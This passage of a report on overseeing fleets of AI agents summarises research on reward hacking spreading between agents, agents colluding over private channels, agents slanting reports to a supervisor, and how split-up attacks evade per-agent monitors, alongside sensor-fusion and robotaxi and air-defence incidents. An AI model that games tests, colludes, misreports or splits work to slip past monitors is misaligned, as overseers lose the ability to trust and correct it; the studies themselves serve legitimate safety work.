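| 0 | 60% | 100% |
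| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the pattern held at other settings. The program worked without being given the exact number of liars, and it helped even when there were none. However, the test was an easy one, because the liars were instructed to push towards the extremes, which the program removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a liar who stayed within the honest agents' range could evade it. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may agree more readily.

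The method also suits agents that only need to agree, not agents that need to combine different evidence. Suppose the traffic agent has seen the upload and puts the chance of an attack at 95%, while the other three guards put it at 10%. A program that drops the highest and lowest reports would discard the report from the only guard that saw the theft. Trimming protects a fleet from a single liar by ignoring any one agent whose report is far from the rest, but the hidden-profile experiments show that such an agent often holds the decisive fact.

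### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also corrupt other agents by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write code aimed at passing a particular test, and to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. A guard would cheat in a similar way if it closed alerts without investigating them because a dashboard counted closed alerts as successes.

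Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their colleagues' code. An automatic check marked code in this record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast comes from live teams, where some problems may have tempted all the agents to cheat more than other problems did. A later experiment controlled what the record contained. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheats and 96% when it held one. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time without an accepted cheat in the record and 86% of the time with one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Luna's high starting rate fits another of Vaid's findings. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing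 the visible tests is accepted made 30 of 68 cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty record and no such sentence.

Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheats but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A fleet that mixes models might therefore contain some agents that resist the effect, although Vaid tested only one model from Anthropic.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Cheating spread this way on only one of the two programming problems, and on the other no agent copied the planted one. Some of the spread may also have come from seeing honest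 attempts fail, since agents that saw six honest agents fail cheated 14% of the time, while agents that saw an empty record never cheated.

Cheating also carried over to new problems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%, so a summary can evidently lose a bad habit as well as useful evidence.

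Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning the others early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already marked as accepted. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them.

Most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid describes no comparison group for that experiment, so it is unclear how many would have cheated without seeing one.

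An accepted cheat shows agents that cheating is permitted and gives them working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the code visible in the record, which is probably why rejection doesn't stop the cheating from spreading. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would stop it.

Xie and colleagues tested a defence against planted false claims. They built a layer that intercepts every message, splits it into separate claims, checks them against a record of confirmed facts and sends false ones back to be rewritten. In tests on three frameworks, between 89% and 94% of final outputs were free of the planted claim, depending on how strictly the layer checked. When agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, 32% were free of it. When the layer used its strictest setting but only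 detected false claims without blocking them, the figure was 3%, about the same as with no protection.

Blocking has to be selective to be useful. Two existing safeguards that halted whole messages or handovers kept more than three-quarters of outputs clean, but no more than 16% of tasks ended with a result that was both clean and usable. The claim-by-claim layer achieved this in 88% to 93% of tasks, but used 21,000 to 58,000 tokens for each such result, compared with 13,000 for self-review. Every message also has to pass through the layer, so installing it as a single service gives a mesh a central hub. If that hub fails 1% of the time, the fleet also fails 1% of the time.

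## What a pooled record shows overseers and exposes to others

A layer that checks every message also gives its operator a record of everything the fleet reads and does. An overseer can use this record to find harm that is not visible in any single agent's log, but anyone who steals it gets the record of the whole fleet's activity at once.

Suppose someone posing as the accountant sends the four guards separate requests. The login agent resets a password, the mail agent releases a quarantined message, the laptop agent exempts a machine from scanning, and the traffic agent approves a new server. Each guard handles such requests every day, so a monitor that reads only that guard's log won't flag the action, even though the four actions together make a theft possible.

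If each kind of request comes up for a given employee on one night in 100, a company with 1,000 staff sees about ten of each per night, too many to treat each one as an attack. If the requests are independent, all four will come up on the same night for some innocent employee only about once in 100,000 nights. In practice, a single event such as getting a new laptop could prompt several requests, so innocent coincidences would be more common. The joined log would still be far stronger evidence than any of its parts.

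Official guidance reflects this problem. In *When AI agents interact*, published by Australia's National AI Centre, Solomon (2026) writes that safe individual agents don't necessarily make a safe system, and advises companies to evaluate them together. In January 2026, Singapore published a framework for companies that deploy agents, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind. The framework recommends testing the whole workflow and the multi-agent system, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

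### Monitoring agents separately or together

Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on monitors that read one agent's message at a time. Let *ε* be the total variation distance between harmful and harmless messages, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ *ε*.

If *ε* is 0.05 and the monitor flags 1% of harmless messages, it catches at most 6% of harmful ones. A more capable monitor cannot exceed this limit unless it sees more information. The connector example had the same problem, because neither agent's fact changed the probability of a match.

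Hu and Wang tested monitors on harmful programs that agents delivered in separate pieces. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A trained detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 when the pieces contained visible traces of the attack, but about 0.5 when each piece looked ordinary. Joining the pieces into one text did not help. A monitor that checked whether the pieces could fit together into one object scored 1.0, but its designers knew what kind of structure to look for.

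*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint monitoring in more realistic traffic. An AI supervisor divided hacking exercises among agents in different user accounts, and the researchers mixed the resulting conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The separate monitor judged each conversation by itself. The joint monitor also grouped similar conversations from different accounts. When a group accumulated enough weak signs of misuse, a language model read the group's most suspicious conversations together.

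With 100 times as much harmless traffic as harmful, and with each monitor wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations, the joint monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the separate monitor caught 55%. To catch 85% of attacks, the joint monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations and the separate monitor 9%. The improvement is useful, but in a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, even a 1.47% rate means refusing about 400 harmless conversations.

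Brown and colleagues also cite a real case from 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

### Whether a central monitor can read everything

A central monitor has the same reading limits as any other central reader. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, recommends unified logs of all exchanges between agents, but warns that these logs become very large and that much of their content is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight.

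The joint monitor of Brown and colleagues reads very few conversations together, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. But it chooses them partly by how suspicious each one looks alone. If all four guards' actions looked ordinary, the language model might never read them together. Brown and colleagues say that their method needs attacks to leave enough repeated, related evidence, and that its advantage narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large.

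A simple program could catch the four requests without a language model by counting how many guards had changed something for the same employee that night. This avoids the reading limit, but it only catches combinations that someone has thought to look for. Hu and Wang think the main open problem is finding the right way to represent the joined record.

### Looking for collusion

Agents may also cause harm by working together against the fleet's purpose. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on cooperative tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. They gave two agents in each team a private channel, without telling them to misuse it, and compared these teams with teams that had only a public channel. They measured whether the pair's actions gave it an advantage over its teammates, and had a language model score the messages for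 collusion from 0 to 5.

The private channel increased the pair's advantage for 11 of the 19 models, but raised the collusion score by a point or more for only two. Nakamura and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden collusion, but they counted any increase in advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 or more models would show an increase about one time in three. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, the advantage increased for 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The collusion score also rose by at least a point for 15 models. Auditing the private channel significantly reduced collusion.

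Other researchers look for collusion in the models' internal activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduces a benchmark, *NARCBench*, and applies a small classifier called a probe to each agent, then combines the scores. This separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. But all the colluders had been instructed to collude and the honest agents had not, so the probe might have detected the instruction rather than the collusion itself.

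Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the instruction and refused it. Their groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. The published type of probe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained to separate them scored 1.00, but only 0.61 after the researchers removed the instruction from the agents' context.

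They also measured how much the public discussion reveals. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the group's secret goal before the vote. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best reader of the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts, while a probe trained on agents' choices to join or refuse caught 45%. A record of the public discussion is therefore a weak defence if agents can also talk privately. Probes need access to a model's internals, which companies that rent their models usually lack.

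*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses a signal that appears only when an overseer compares agents. The method reads which words each agent's internal state disposes it to say. In 70% of runs with collusion, the colluding pair shared concepts related to concealment, misrepresentation or remorse that no other agent held, compared with 8% of control runs. The shared instruction may explain part of this difference too. The method also did little better than guessing (AUROC 0.519) in a set of scenarios where agents had different roles, as the four guards do.

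### When agents slant their reports

An agent acting alone can mislead an overseer who relies on summaries. If the company judges the traffic agent only by the attacks it misses, the agent may favour a stronger response to every incident than the company does, and choose what to report accordingly.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this kind of conflict. In a standard example, the seriousness of an incident is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The orchestrator wants its response to equal this number, and the agent wants the response to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Only the agent sees the number. The orchestrator knows the bias but cannot check the agent's report.

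An exact report would not be credible, because the agent would gain by exaggerating. The agent can credibly report only which of several intervals the number falls in. With a bias of 0.12, there are two intervals, below and above 0.26, and the orchestrator responds with the midpoint, 0.13 or 0.63. An agent that sees exactly 0.26 wants a response of 0.38, which is halfway between the two responses, so it is indifferent. For any other number, it prefers the response for the interval that number falls in, so it has no reason to lie.

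The table compares this advice with letting the agent decide. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives the intervals for the first four rows. The errors are root-mean-square values calculated from the example.

| Agent's bias | Number of intervals | Error if the agent advises | Error if the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
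| 0.08 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 | 0.30 |

In every row except the last, delegating is better because the agent's bias does less harm than the information lost in vague reports. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme.

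Several of the premises are doubtful for AI agents. The traffic agent knows things the orchestrator doesn't, but the company seldom knows the size or direction of the agent's bias. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found in *Communication Breakdown* that asking for advice can be better than delegating when the expert's bias is uncertain. An attacker may also have taken over the agent. That would be an extreme conflict, in which case Dessein's result allows for a veto. The six agencies advise companies to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to require human approval for high-impact actions. That would rule out letting the guards cut off servers by themselves.

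The theory also assumes that the orchestrator accounts for the agent's bias, but a language model in that role might accept an exaggerated report as accurate. In the example, the agent could then add 0.12 to every number and always get the response its bias favours. The company would in effect have delegated the decision to the agent while believing that it had kept control.

Supervisors between the agents and the centre further complicate the choice. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that a senior official can improve a junior's advice to a minister by filtering it, if the two officials have opposite biases. For some levels of conflict, this filtering makes delegation worse than advice.

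The premise that nobody can check the report no longer holds when raw logs are available. If the orchestrator gets the logs directly from the server and can read them well, its error in the example falls to zero without delegation. If the agent selects which logs to send, it can still leave out inconvenient ones. Economists treat this as a separate problem, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes it as one where agents can withhold information but not lie. The orchestrator can treat missing logs as a bad sign if it knows which logs should exist.

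### What leaks and what a breach exposes

The messages an orchestrator uses to check its agents may contain information the agents should not have shared. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams in which a coordinator directs workers. Messages between agents leaked private data at a rate of 68.8%, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. By the researchers' count, auditing only the final outputs would miss 41.7% of violations. These figures are for centralised teams, so they don't show whether a mesh would leak more or less.

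Telling agents to protect privacy is not enough. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite tests in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit instructions. They recommend giving each agent only the data it may pass on. Agents can also work with placeholders, which a trusted program replaces with the real values after checking who may see them. The orchestrator could then match the accountant's login to a hotel booking without seeing the accountant's name.

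How much data a thief gets depends on where the company keeps it. Suppose each machine independently has a 2% chance of a breach in a year.

- **Each guard keeps only its own logs.** There is a 7.8% chance of at least one breach, but a single breach exposes only one guard's logs. The chance of losing all four sets is about one in six million.
- **A centre also holds a copy of all the logs.** The chance of losing everything rises to 2%.
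- **Every guard in a mesh holds all the logs.** The chance of losing everything is 7.8%, so this is the worst arrangement for privacy even though it has no centre.

These figures understate the danger of keeping separate logs if all the guards run the same software, since one flaw could let a thief into all four machines. They also leave out the extra value of a joined record to a thief, who could learn from it where the accountant is, which accounts the accountant uses and what the guards have missed. The six agencies warn that pooled data makes agent systems attractive targets, and recommend isolating agents from one another and preventing them from altering the logs.

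Isolation and unified logging conflict only if the agents can read the unified log. A company can send copies of all the logs to a store that no agent can read, so that a hijacked guard learns nothing from it. The store remains a target, but the company can limit the damage from a breach by deleting old records and restricting who may search the rest.

### Who can stop the fleet

Whoever controls the orchestrator at the centre of a star network can see and direct all the work. An insider who took over the four guards' orchestrator could read the staff's mail and tell every guard to ignore a theft. The same control lets a legitimate operator stop the fleet from one place, provided the agents act only on the orchestrator's instructions.

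In a decentralised fleet, a stop order has to reach every agent. If it reaches each agent 99% of the time, independently of the others, it reaches all four guards 96% of the time, but reaches every agent in a fleet of 100 only 37% of the time. Agents may also start sub-agents that the operator doesn't know about. The six agencies therefore recommend keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent that isn't on it.

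A more reliable method is to make permission expire. The agencies recommend credentials that end with the job and a central service that checks authorisation for every request. An agent that misses the stop order then loses its permission to act. The guards could still combine their evidence in a mesh, because only the authority to act would be centralised.

But a failure of the permission service would disable the guards, perhaps during an attack. The agencies' general advice is for agents to stop and call a human when uncertain, but it is not safe for a guard to stop watching. When the service is down, the company could let the guards keep reading logs and raising alarms but not disconnect machines. This fits the agencies' advice to keep some functions running when others fail.

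Telling agents to stop is less reliable than removing their access. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In 2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each had spent more than eight hours on the search before a human ended it.

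An operator also cannot directly stop agents that belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues distinguish fleets that one organisation governs from those in which several organisations agree on rules and none controls the whole. Singapore has updated its framework to cover third-party agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. If an outside firm ran the mail agent, the company could revoke the agent's access to the mail server but could not shut the agent down. The contract would have to specify who can shut it down and how quickly.

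## Benchmarks and incidents from vehicle and air-defence fleets

Self-driving cars and air-defence units face the original fusion problem, which is to combine sensor measurements of the same physical objects from different places. A car waiting to turn may not see a cyclist behind a parked lorry, while a car across the junction can. Engineers call pooling these views cooperative perception. They can test it on recordings with known answers, and there are detailed public records of failures in fleets in service.

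### Raw data, features or objects

A car's perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby objects. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio links connect vehicles with their surroundings. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) divides cooperative perception methods by the stage of perception at which cars share their data.

- **Early fusion** shares raw sensor data, such as the points that a laser scanner measures. The receiving car adds them to its own and looks for objects in the combined set. If a cyclist returns only a few points to each car, neither may recognise the cyclist without the other's points.
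- **Intermediate fusion** shares features, the arrays of numbers that a neural network computes partway through its work. The receiving car merges the arrays and finishes the computation.
- **Late fusion** shares finished detections, usually as boxes with a position and a size. The receiving car has to work out which boxes describe the same object, and then merge them.

Early fusion therefore sends raw observations, and the other two send summaries. None of the three needs a centre, because each car can itself combine what it receives.

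*SimBEV2X* (2026) describes the practical obstacles to sharing raw data or features between cars. Raw data exceed the capacity of current vehicle radio links. Features are more compact, but accuracy drops sharply unless all the cars compute them with the same network, so cars from different manufacturers could seldom use each other's features. Late fusion avoids both problems because cars share only lists of boxes, which any car can read.

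### Accuracy and data rates

*UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) compares the three methods on recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors at several intersections. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, which is higher when a method finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the space that the two cover together. The table shows one of the benchmark's several intermediate methods, V2X-ViT.

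| Method | Vehicles | Heavy vehicles | Pedestrians | Two-wheelers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 40.9 | 17.6 | 0.7 | 13.8 | 18.3 |
| Early fusion | 41.1 | 24.8 | 3.5 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
| Intermediate fusion (V2X-ViT) | 46.2 | 22.2 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| Late fusion | 24.6 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

Early and intermediate fusion scored almost the same. When the test required only 30% overlap, V2X-ViT led 27.5 to 25.8. All the scores are low, partly because the test used an intersection that was not in the training data.

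Late fusion did worse than not sharing at all. The merging caused this, not lost information, because the receiving car still had its own detections and could have ignored the others. *UrbanIng-V2X* attributes the problem to the difficulty of matching the cars' lists of objects. *CoSDH* (2025) found a similar problem on DAIR-V2X, another set of recordings. Merging added doubtful detections that turned out to be false, and sometimes replaced the receiving car's boxes with worse ones from other cars. On two simulated datasets, OPV2V and V2XSim, late fusion reached acceptable accuracy while sharing very little data.

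The loss from late fusion also depends on the type of object being detected. *Real-World Deployment of Cloud-based Autonomous Mobility Systems for Outdoor and Indoor Environments* (2025) compared late fusion with early fusion in a system with several sensor nodes. For vehicles in sunny weather, early fusion scored 0.996 out of 1 and late fusion 0.918. For vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, the scores were 0.654 and 0.423, and in heavy snow they fell to 0.585 and 0.326. Each sensor can usually detect a lorry on its own, but a distant pedestrian may leave only weak traces in each sensor's data. A sensor that reports only finished detections leaves out those traces, just as a vote leaves out the strength of the voter's evidence.

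Late fusion's main advantage is its low data rate. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) measured the rates for three kinds of finished result on DAIR-V2X-Seq, a version of DAIR-V2X with continuous sequences. Sharing detections took about 3.5 kilobytes per second, and sharing tracks, which follow each object over time, took 4.1. Sharing predictions of where each object would go next took 40.0, without a corresponding gain in performance.

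A laser scanner that measures 100,000 points ten times a second, at 16 bytes per point, produces 16 megabytes per second. That is about 4,600 times the rate for detections, although compression would narrow the gap. The data rates and accuracy scores in the table come from different recordings, so they can't be used to work out how much more data each extra point of accuracy requires.

### Delay, position error and false reports

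Shared data are useful only if the receiver can place them correctly. If a box of length *L* is displaced lengthwise by a distance *d*, its overlap with the true box, as a share of the space they cover together, is

(*L* − *d*) / (*L* + *d*).

This falls below one half when *d* exceeds *L*/3. For a car 4.5 metres long, the limit is 1.5 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.11 seconds. For a pedestrian 0.6 metres across, the limit is 0.2 metres, which the pedestrian walks in 0.14 seconds. Errors in the sender's estimate of its own position or heading have the same effect. A car that misjudges its heading by one degree misplaces everything 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, more than four times the limit for the pedestrian.

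Delay and misalignment affect the three methods differently. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, describes early fusion as sensitive to both. The points from one vehicle can appear in two places, so the detector receives a smeared or doubled shape. In intermediate fusion, features land on the wrong patch of road and mix with those that belong there. In late fusion, the receiver may fail to match two boxes for the same cyclist and count two cyclists.

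Delay is simplest to correct in late fusion. If a message gives an object's speed and the time of measurement, the receiver can estimate where the object is now. A single laser scan doesn't contain the speed, so the receiver would have to estimate it from several scans. This is a reason to share tracks, which include speed and need only slightly more data than detections.

A car with a broken sensor, or one controlled by an attacker, can report an object that does not exist and make other cars brake. It can also help hide a real object, for example if its inaccurate bounding box replaces an accurate one. With late fusion, the receiver can at least trace a false object to the car that reported it. False data are harder to trace with the other methods, because they enter the computation before any objects have been identified.

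Cross-checking catches some of these reports. If a car's laser beams pass through the space where another car has reported a lorry, the report is wrong. But the receiver cannot make this check in places it cannot see, which is where it most needs other cars' reports. There it needs a third view, and if it has only two conflicting accounts, slowing down may be safest. To catch a hidden object, it must also know which areas each car could see, because a list of detected objects looks the same whether a street is empty or unseen.

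### An overloaded centre in San Francisco

Robotaxi fleets in service depend on a centre in another way. The cars drive themselves but can request help from remote staff, so part of the authority to act sits outside the car. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account of what happened to its robotaxis.

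Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. On the day of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many cars requested confirmation at once, and the resulting backlog delayed some replies. Waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, instructed its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

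Long delays can build up quickly when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. Suppose twenty staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can handle 40 a minute between them. If 10 requests a minute arrive on a normal day, few cars wait. If 60 a minute arrive during a power cut, the queue grows by 20 cars every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next to join will wait 15 minutes. Halving the number of requests would prevent the queue from forming. These figures are illustrative, since Waymo's account of the power cut does not give the number of requests or the waiting times.

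Waymo's main technical change was to send its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. One message from the centre can then replace many requests for confirmation from the cars, but a human checks fewer of their decisions. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment and is now adapting them to a larger fleet.

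Giving the cars more independence does not solve every problem in such a jam. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing them could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. This task favours a central view because someone has to see how the cars are blocking one another.

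### A fleet that stopped in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. According to Reuters (2026), police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it affected at least 100 cars. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, much of it stationary on an elevated ring road. Repeated attempts to reach customer service went unanswered. Nobody was injured, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

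Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cause was more likely a breakdown in communication between the cars and their central system than a fault in the driving software. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states as fact that the cars lost their cloud connection and followed a rule to stop where they were. But Baidu had not disclosed the cause five months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

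If the explanation is right, the centre in Wuhan or the link to it failed, whereas San Francisco's centre was working but overloaded. A backup centre helps with failure as long as it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first, and with overload only if it adds capacity. In both cities, much of the harm depended on what the cars did while they waited. Stopping may be a reasonable precaution for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but 100 cars stopping in traffic lanes at the same moment create a new danger.

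Zhu argued that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over by themselves. According to 凤凰网's commentary, a draft national standard completed in June 2026 would require the driving system to respond reasonably with its own resources when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

The authorities also responded to the outage centrally. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that it had resumed by July. Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August.

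Many robotaxis can also get stuck at the same time without a central failure. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco during the holiday. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes how several cars could not get through flooded streets in the same city in November and caused traffic jams. Cars that run the same software are likely to get stuck in the same flood, even if each drives independently. Central control allowed Waymo to respond by pausing the whole service.

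### Isolated and connected Patriot batteries

US Navy ships with the Cooperative Engagement Capability all work from the same radar measurements. The Patriot missile batteries that the US Army took to Iraq in 2003 had much less data to share. They shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

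The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the links between air-defence systems, and the ability to match their tracks, were "simply not there", and that a battery could be "very much alone". The board also criticised the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft and a largely automatic operating style in which crews learned to trust the software.

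The first loss, on 22 March, fits the board's description of an isolated battery. A battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

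In the second case, several units were in contact and all made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that a battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile on 2 April and notified a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. A second battery then detected the aircraft and reached the same conclusion. The agreement made all three "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch. The official summary does not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, but their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent judgements would have been.

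The board's figures show why such agreement could be dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. Suppose a battery's software recognised every real missile but mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. If a second battery with the same error rate but independent errors had to confirm each alarm, the expected number of false alarms would fall to 0.04. If the second battery repeated half of the first one's mistakes, about 20 false alarms would remain.

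Connecting batteries that share only their conclusions may therefore increase confidence without improving accuracy much. A different kind of evidence, such as a reliable record of where friendly aircraft were flying, would have been a better check than a second battery of the same type.

The two cases are not enough to estimate how much a shared picture would have helped overall. That would require the number of friendly aircraft that the connected and the isolated batteries each tracked, and how often each group misidentified one. Investigators examined the engagements that went wrong, and there is usually no accident report when a good connection saves an aircraft.

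Investigators could not determine how much each cause contributed, even to a single accident. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including overly broad criteria for classifying missiles, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery's isolation. A working identification signal would have prevented the engagement even with the battery isolated. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

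### When a shared picture fails unnoticed

Ships in a well-connected group can make the same kind of mistake. In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Both crew members of the destroyed jet ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser was the air-defence command for its group of ships but had rejoined the others only three days earlier.

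Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, summarises the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the data network that connected the ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The system for identifying friendly aircraft was also unreliable, but the cruiser's crew believed that both were working. They thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and they had labelled the two jets "unknown".

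The Cooperative Engagement Capability did not prevent USS Gettysburg from misidentifying friendly aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that friendly-aircraft signals were not matching up with the system's tracks. Ships that share exact measurements can all know where an aircraft is without knowing whose it is. Two other sources of evidence were also weak, because the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and a radar aircraft overhead was having problems.

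This crew mistook an incomplete picture for a complete one. A fusion system can reduce that risk by showing which sources are reporting and how old their data are, because a crew that knows its links are down can ask for confirmation or hold fire. An orchestrator would need the same information about the four guards, since silence from the traffic agent could mean that the network is quiet or that the agent has crashed.

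The group also had the right information, but the people who had it were not the ones with the power to fire. Seck reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a missile, and that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute of each other, so even a prompt order might have come too late.

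As in the Patriot cases, several causes acted together. In its summary, the US Navy emphasises too little joint training, crew members' failure to challenge one another forcefully and a lack of cohesion in the group. The Navy then spent more than $55 million correcting its ships' combat system and introduced 15 training initiatives. If such mistakes become rarer, it will be hard to tell whether better equipment or better training is the reason.

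## Reports from software agent teams in use

Several companies that build language-model agents have published accounts of running them in teams. Some of these fleets had hundreds of agents and worked for weeks, a scale few controlled experiments could match. But the companies sell agents or the models behind them, and they choose which projects to describe.

### Parallel researchers under a lead agent

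In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind the research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent plans how to answer a question and creates subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context window. The subagents send summaries of what they find to the lead agent, which combines them and decides on the answer.

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. This is presumably a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%. The team did especially well on questions that split into independent searches, such as finding all the board members of a long list of companies.

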